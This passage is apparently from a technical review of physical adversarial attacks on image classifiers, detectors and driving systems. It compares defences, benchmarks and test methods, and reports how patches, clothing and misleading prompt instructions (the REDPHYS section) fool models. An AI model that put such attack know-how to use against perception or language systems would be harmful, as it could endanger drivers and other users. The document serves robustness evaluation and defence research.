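| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 100% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion training | 100% | 90.5% |

Adversarial training on norm-bounded examples helped somewhat. The best of several versions improved the result from 25% to 42.5%, a difference of only seven pictures in a test of 40 signs. Most of the other versions were at best slightly better than no defence.

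Smoothing did better, but probably not because of its certificate. The certified L2 radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies and σ = 0.25. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.6. Changing every value in a 7 by 7 pixel patch by half the range produces a change with an L2 norm of about 6. The smoothed classifier apparently resisted many changes much larger than its certified radius.

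The same defences did worse on faces. The most robust network trained against norm-bounded attacks classified under 40% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change the glasses, and under 70% without an attack. Accuracy with smoothing fell below 20% against fairly weak attacks and almost to zero against strong ones.

Poor training does not explain these results. The networks had learned to resist norm-bounded attacks, but stickers and glasses pose a different problem. Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of model with the perturbations they were trained to resist. At an L-infinity bound of 8/255, the traffic-sign network trained at 16/255 still classified 87% of signs correctly, compared with 25% for the undefended network. For faces, the figures were 74% and 0%.

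### Training on rectangles instead

Occlusion training replaces the norm ball with the rectangle model of a physical attack. The method slides a grey rectangle over each training picture to find where it raises the loss most. It then runs projected gradient descent on the pixels inside the rectangle and trains the network on the result. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tries only those. It reached 84% on the stop signs.

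Wu and colleagues also tested square patches of several sizes on faces and on traffic signs in general. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Share of image covered | Faces: no defence | Faces: norm training | Faces: occlusion training | Signs: no defence | Signs: norm training | Signs: occlusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 88.4% |
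| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% | 33.1% | 51.1% | 72.3% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 40.8% | 58.7% |

Norm training helped against patches of every size on traffic signs but made face networks more vulnerable to small patches. All eight norm-trained face networks did worse than the undefended one against 5% patches, with accuracies from 22% to 57%. The network in the table lost only five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is too little to explain why it did worse against these patches.

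Occlusion training has limits too. The face network was trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the picture, and its advantage mostly disappeared when the patch covered 25%. On traffic signs, the training that gave 90.5% accuracy against stickers lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 98.7% to 92.5%. The tests also favoured occlusion training, since stickers, glasses and patches all resemble the rectangles it uses.

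### Carry-over between digital attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, training 48 networks against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks were digital, including those that imitated fog and snow, so the experiment measures whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another, not whether it holds when a camera captures the image.

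Their score compares a network with one trained for the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means the network did as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The last column below gives the average score for six attacks the networks had not trained on: fog, snow, warping, striped noise, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and changes bounded in the L1 norm.

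| L-infinity bound in training | Accuracy without attack | Score against L-infinity attacks | Mean score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carried over, since every norm-trained network beat the undefended one on the other attacks. But between 4/255 and 16/255, the L-infinity score rose by 17 points while the mean score on the other attacks fell by about 5. Choosing a network by its L-infinity score alone would therefore have meant choosing one that did worse, on average, against the other attacks.

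Training with L2 bounds transferred better than training with L-infinity bounds, possibly because an L2 bound lets the attack change a few pixels a lot, so training includes a wider range of changes. The best L2-trained network used a bound of about 9.4, with pixel values scaled from zero to one, and had a mean score of 50.7. Training on L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice the computation and raised the mean score only to 50.9.

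In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used all of ImageNet and a partly new set of eight attacks. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 10.0% after L-infinity training at 8/255 and 13.9% after L2 training. The gains from L-infinity training varied widely by attack. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% against a pattern like wood grain and from 0.1% to 15.6% against snow. It barely rose against striped noise (0.9% to 1.2%) or coloured polygons laid over the picture (0% to 0.7%), which are probably the closest of the eight attacks to a sticker.

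The same tests also show that a model can fail completely against a norm-bounded attack and still do better than a norm-trained model against other attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, got 0% of images right under an L-infinity attack of 4/255 but averaged 19.2% against the other eight attacks. The norm-trained ResNet-50 got 38.9% under the L-infinity attack and averaged 10.0% against the others. Ranking the two models by their norm-based scores would therefore give the wrong order for the other attacks. The comparison doesn't show that norm training is useless, because ConvNeXt-V2-large is also bigger and was trained on more images.

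### Detectors, patches and clothing in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from person detectors. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector trained against norm-bounded attacks with a filter for the strong patterns typical of physical attacks. The filter uses a wavelet transform to split a greyscale copy of the picture into detail at several scales. It then blurs any region of the picture where the detail is unusually strong, and the detector runs on the blurred picture.

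The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision, which was about 96% without an attack. The norm-trained version used an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The team optimised the attacks again for each defence, so the attacker knew which defence was in use.

| Attack | No defence | Norm training | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a board | 37.0% | 55.5% | 58.8% | 88.0% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 8.9% | 9.6% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
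| Patterned clothing | 0.2% | 29.1% | 15.9% | 70.1% |
| Camouflage clothing | 0.3% | 39.6% | 4.7% | 54.6% |
| Imperceptible change to the whole image | 12.3% | 93.3% | 18.5% | 93.2% |

Training against norm-bounded attacks almost completely stopped the imperceptible attack, and the detector scored 93%. The same detector scored between 10% and 55% against patches and clothing, so the norm-based test would have been a very poor guide to its performance against a printed T-shirt. The filter raised precision against the T-shirt from 9% to 60% but did little against the imperceptible attack, so a detector can resist a physical attack without resisting norm-bounded ones.

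The filter misses faint perturbations because they change the detail in an image too little to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel value changes by more than ε, the detail at level i changes by at most 2ⁱε. The filter blurs a region when the detail there exceeds 2ⁱ⁻¹ × 0.17, so a perturbation below 0.085, or about 22/255, can't trigger it by itself at any level.

A pattern with little detail can still be a large change to the pixels. A patch of one flat colour, for example, has no detail except at its edges, however much it differs from the clothes underneath. So their reverse argument, that a pattern with little detail must be a small change that norm training would handle, doesn't follow. It works better as a description of what attackers tend to find. When the team restricted the patch to low-contrast patterns that the filter would miss, precision with the filter alone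 was 58.8%, but adding norm training raised it to 92.7%. Norm training seems to force the attacker to use stronger patterns, which the filter detects.

### An attacker who doesn't know about the defence

The simulated attackers could test their patterns on the defended detector. Zhang and colleagues also used existing videos of people wearing adversarial clothes that other researchers had designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. For each of two designs, they took 192 frames from indoor and outdoor scenes with three actors each.

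Norm training alone raised average precision from 0.2% to 99.0% for the patterned clothes and from 5.9% to 100% for the camouflage. Robustness to imperceptible changes therefore protected the detector almost completely against these real garments. In the simulations, where the attacker adapted to the norm-trained detector, average precision was only 29.1% for the clothes and 39.6% for the camouflage.

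The videos differ from the simulations both in what the attacker knows and in the printing and filming, which weaken a pattern. But printing and filming can't be the main reason here, because the same garments in the same frames defeated the undefended detector. A pattern designed for one detector often fails on another that has learned to rely on different features. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains detectors on examples that include patches, found something similar in image files, where patches computed on an undefended Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on one trained this way.

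This protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence or not having access to a similar model. Someone who can download the norm-trained detector can design new clothes to fool it. The simulations suggest those clothes would work much better, although nobody in this study printed and filmed them.

### When to expect carry-over

Training a model on unrealistic adversarial examples, meaning ones that could never exist, sometimes protects it fully against realistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this outside computer vision by training models on unrealistic examples and attacking them with realistic ones. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

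| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifying film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Detecting Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the unrealistic examples came from projected gradient descent with an L2 bound, and none of them obeyed the rules that real network traffic has to follow. Training on them still removed the errors on realistic examples. For film reviews, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, while the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Generating more unrealistic examples didn't help with reviews or malware.

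Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that robustness to norm-bounded attacks carries over to realistic ones only if both attacks change the same features, in a similar direction and by a similar amount. In the botnet data, both attacks mainly changed one feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular port. Their directions were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic changes were about two thousand times as large as the norm-bounded ones, relative to the distance between harmless and malicious files.

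These conditions fit the botnet and malware results better than the film review result. The film reviews had a cosine similarity of 0.89, slightly higher than the botnet data, but training on unrealistic examples helped much less. The team attributes this to the realistic examples being more spread out, so the unrealistic ones did not cover many of them. The malware comparison is also harder to interpret because the gradient attack used a neural network to generate examples for a random forest.

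The same conditions help explain the image results. A network trained at 8/255 learns to ignore small changes spread over the whole picture, while a sticker makes much larger changes in one place. Robustness should carry over best to physical changes that are faint and widespread, such as a weak projected pattern or a nearly transparent smudge on the lens. Protection is guaranteed if the recorded change stays within a certified radius, and we have some reason to expect it slightly outside that radius. None of these experiments tested a faint, widespread physical change on a norm-trained model.

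## How can robustness to physical attacks be measured?

A detector can resist imperceptible changes to an image and still miss a person wearing a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern. Researchers have therefore built tests that aren't based on norms, ranging from rendered scenes to drives on real roads. The more realistic tests are slower and harder to repeat, which is partly why norm-based benchmarks are still the most common.

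### What the norm benchmark reports

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers. Its main score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may add any perturbation within a norm bound. The attacker is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

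- Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size
- a second version of Auto-PGD that aims for particular wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square, which alters random squares of the image and needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. That rule matters a lot for some models. In the same paper, one face-recognition network at a bound of about 8/255 kept 88.8% accuracy against Square and 16.9% against FAB. Each version of Auto-PGD cut accuracy to 0.9%, and the four attacks together cut it to zero.

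*VanillaBench* gives the leading scores as of July 2026. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer model.

| Images | Bound | Best robust accuracy | Same model without attack | Average robust accuracy of all listed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 76.4% |
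| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 46.7% |

The L2 bound of 0.5 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by about 2.3/255. On ImageNet, the best model misclassifies 38% of the attacked photographs, but it misclassifies 21% with no attack, so the attack accounts for about 17 percentage points.

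RobustBench uses the L2 and L-infinity norms because researchers had studied them most, and it makes no claim about attacks seen through a camera. It also scores models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with ordinary corruptions, but those corruptions aren't optimised to fool the model.

### Bounding the scene instead of the pixels

The smallest step towards a physical test is to limit what causes the image to change, as Liu and colleagues did in 2018 for lighting and surface shape. The score is the share of rendered scenes that the model mislabels.

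However, limits on scene properties such as lighting and shape have no common unit, and the same number can mean something different in another renderer. This makes scores from two teams hard to compare.

### Patches pasted into real photographs

In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, took real street photographs and rendered only the patch. They marked 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 pictures and worked out two transformations for each sign. One stretches a flat patch to match the angle of the sign. The other matches the light:

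colour in the photograph = α × colour in the file + β

β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a sign in shade, black in the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the pattern keeps 40% of its contrast.

Each trial uses one sign that the detector recognises without a patch. The attack succeeds if the detector misses or mislabels the sign once the patch is on. The attacker knows the detector but has to use the same patch for every sign of a given type.

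Hingun and colleagues compared this with the simpler test common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign at a random place in a photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives attack success rates for patches 10 inches (25 cm) square and for pairs of 10-by-20-inch patches. The last three detectors had been trained on patch attacks.

| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Two large patches, simple test | Two large patches, realistic test |
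|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, patch-trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, patch-trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

Realistic placement roughly halved the success of small patches on ordinary detectors. YOLOF looked much weaker than Faster R-CNN in the simple test but about equal in the realistic one. Lighting mattered more than angle, and without the relighting step, the attack success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

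Besides placement, the two tests differ in how the patch was designed. In the simple test, the attacker designed it on the same drawing used for testing, which is easier than designing it for signs nobody has photographed yet.

On a version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the patch-trained DINO missed 9.4% of unaltered signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to the patches used in training. Without the test on unaltered signs, the low miss rate under attack would have looked like excellent robustness.

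*REAP* checked its rendering against photographs of 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered colours were off by about 0.11 on average, or 28/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That error is small enough for testing a bold patch, but it is more than three times an L-infinity bound of 8/255, so this method probably can't show whether a faint perturbation would survive. *REAP* also tests only single images and adds the patch after the photo is taken, so the patch itself has no sensor noise or motion blur.

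### Photographs of printed patches

A photograph of a printed attack captures the effects of the printer, the lighting and the camera, so nobody has to model them. *APRICOT* (Braunegg et al., 2020) provides over 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches, taken in public places at various distances and angles. Each patch was designed to make one of three object detectors report an object that wasn't there, so the basic score is whether a detector reports that object.

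The drawback is that the pictures can't be changed, so, as Hingun and colleagues point out, the patches have a fixed size and location. The attack is also fixed, so a new detector may ignore these patches only because nobody designed them to fool it. Testing a patch made for that detector would require more printing and photography.

### Real scenes, reconstructed

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine real surroundings with free choice of viewpoint. They photograph a scene from many sides and reconstruct it by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program then attaches the patch to an object's surface in the reconstruction and renders it from any position.

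To test whether the renderings predict real results, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They then rendered the same views. The table also includes an overlay test, which warps the flat patch to fit the view and pastes it into the picture. Each image is one trial, and the attack succeeded if the classifier, a vision transformer, gave the attacker's label.

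| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | *AdvScene* | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
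| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The overlay test is off by only six points overall, but by 60 points for close views from the side, where the real patch almost never worked. *AdvScene* is much more accurate for those views. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the photographs, but this figure compares the two overall averages, 46.0% and 45.3%, not the results for each image. Beyond 3 m, *AdvScene* overestimates success by about 15 to 17 points.

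They then ran a larger test on 59 scenes centred on an object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. For attacks that only need the model to fail, they defined the attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate in the same views without it. Success was highest near the view the attacker had designed the patch for, and usually fell quickly as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, it often fell faster on one side than on the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

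Expectation over transformation (EOT) was the only technique that greatly widened the range of views from which attacks worked, and nearly all of the gain came from including changes of angle, position and size. Patches optimised only for blur and noise hardly worked.

Yuan and Zhang also penalised the L2 norm of the patch with several weights, from none to strong. The success curves largely overlapped, so within this range the size of the pixel change had little effect on where a patch worked. This may not hold for the bounds on the leaderboard, because the penalty set no fixed limit and the rendered test leaves out printing errors, which do the most damage to small changes. *AdvScene* also leaves out weather, shadows, reflections and motion blur. Road signs are usually well over 3 m from a car's camera, so the driving results need more caution than the rest.

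### From a detector to a car

All of these tests score a model's output on a single image. A car combines many images before it acts, and its software may brake for a sign that the detector detected earlier but no longer does.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector make a complete driving system run the sign. None of the representative earlier attacks they tested did. Those attacks hadn't used realistic sign sizes for an approaching car, or accounted for how the car moves and how its software handles detections. An attack the team designed around these factors did cause violations, so the failure of the earlier attacks didn't show that the driving system was safe.

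*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by part of the same group, then tested commercial products. It found that published attacks could work every time against certain functions of some commercial systems, but that success rates overall were much lower than expected. A likely reason is what the paper calls spatial memorization, in which a system that has recognised a sign keeps it in memory for that location even if later frames don't show it.

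An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, while one who wants the system to detect a fake sign needs to succeed only briefly. Wang and colleagues calculate that the system-level success rates of these two kinds of attack can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. The usual success rate, measured on the model alone, can differ from the system-level rate by about 50 points.

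### What 80% of frames can mean

Suppose an attack hides a sign in 80% of frames, and the car accepts a sign once the detector finds it in at least three frames out of five. If frames were independent, the chance of that in one window of five would be

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8%. The attack seems to have become stronger, since it now beats 94% of windows. But an approach contains many windows. Over 20 separate ones, the chance that the car accepts the sign at least once is

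1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ = 0.70

So an attack that works in 80% of frames works in only 30% of encounters. If the car checks the latest five frames after every new frame instead of using separate windows, it accepts the sign about 90% of the time.

But frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same place in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. The effect on the car depends on how long the runs of success and failure last. In every row below, the attack hides the sign in 80% of frames overall, and an approach has 100 frames in 20 separate windows.

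| How the frames are related | Chance that the car accepts the sign at least once |
|---|---|
| All independent | 70% |
| Same result within each window, windows independent | 99% |
| Same result throughout an approach | 20% |
| Hidden in the first 80 frames of every approach, visible in the last 20 | 100%, but late |

Short runs help the car, because frames in which the patch fails come in groups that can fill a window, but runs as long as the approach help the attacker. For example, if the sun is behind the camera on some drives and not on others, the patch may work throughout one drive and fail throughout the next.

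The last row shows why timing needs to be measured separately. At 10 frames per second and 50 km/h, the last 20 frames cover the final 28 m, but a car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs 32 m to stop. The car would therefore have to brake harder than that to stop at the sign, even though it would recognise the sign every time.

Whether a real attack works depends mostly on distance and angle, so its failures occur in consecutive frames. A patch that works only close up is a poor way to hide a sign from a car with spatial memorization, because the car has probably stored the sign before the patch starts to work. Spatial memorization also helps attacks that create fake signs. If an attack makes the detector report a nonexistent sign in just 20% of independent frames, the car accepts the sign in 70% of encounters.

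Road tests include all of this, along with the printer, the weather and the car's own software, but they are expensive, sometimes dangerous and hard to repeat under the same conditions. With a closed commercial system, an outside tester can see that an attack failed but often can't tell whether the detector, the memory or some other part stopped it.

### Language models and robots

Recent benchmarks apply attacks to newer kinds of model, but their names can suggest more physical testing than they include. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tests 13 models that answer questions about pictures, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Its 832 questions concern physical situations such as driving and robot handling, but the attacks edit image files or prompts. Most of the perturbation attacks use an L-infinity bound of 16/255. The attacker computes each perturbation on other, publicly available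 models and has one try.

The score is the share of questions a model answers wrongly under attack. The models got 32.9% wrong without an attack, so the last column below subtracts that.

| Attack | Wrong answers | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions added to the text prompt | 64.8% | 31.9 points |
| Chain-of-Attack, a perturbation of the whole image | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
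| FOA-Attack, a perturbation of the whole image | 48.1% | 15.2 points |
| Simple blend with another picture, no optimisation | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| PhysPatch, confined to plausible regions | 33.0% | 0.1 points |

PhysPatch, the attack designed to be physically plausible, had almost no effect, so its raw score of "33% attack success" would be misleading. This result doesn't show that physical attacks on these models fail, because Lou and colleagues didn't print the patch, and an attacker who could query the model or inspect its weights might do much better.

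*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks simulated robots that choose their movements from camera images. The robots use world models, which are networks that keep a running estimate of the situation and predict what will happen next. These attacks are also purely digital. The attacker has the model's weights and can change every pixel of the camera image within an L-infinity bound.

The experiment is useful here because it varies which frames the attacker can change. The score is the robot's performance averaged over bounds from zero to about 31/255, where 1 is close to a perfect run. For the most robust of the four agents, under an attack on its estimate of how well it is doing, the results on four tasks were:

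| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half only | 0.68 |
| Second half only | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 |

Three of these attacks changed half of the frames, but the early and alternating ones did more harm than the late one. An early error gets into the robot's running estimate and affects later movements, even after the attack has stopped. Memory helps a traffic-sign system resist an attacker who hides signs, because it preserves correct detections, but in these robots it can preserve the attacker's error. A tester therefore can't work out an attack's effect from the share of frames changed alone, even knowing that the system has a memory.

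### What a report of physical robustness should state

To judge a robustness measurement, readers first need to know what the attacker could change and by how much, in physical units such as centimetres of sticker or watts of light. It also matters what the attacker knew about the model and its defences, how many prints or trial photographs they could use, and whether anyone printed or projected the attack. In the 2026 clothing experiments, for example, the norm-trained detector did far worse once the simulated attacker adapted to it.

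A report should also give the range of distances, angles and lighting tested, with results for each part of the range. An average over all views depends on how many pictures the testers happened to take from each position, and it can hide an error as large as the 60 points in the overlay test.

Attack success can be counted by photograph, video frame, recognised sign or car that failed to stop. For a claim about driving, the sample size is the number of separate approaches to the sign, however many frames each one contains. If an attack fails in all 20 approaches, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at that rate, 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty). Collecting a thousand frames from those approaches would barely reduce this uncertainty.

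Finally, the testers should repeat the same views with the object unaltered, to find out how often the model fails without an attack. Preferably, they should also repeat them with a plain patch of the same size, like the grey one Zhu and colleagues used.
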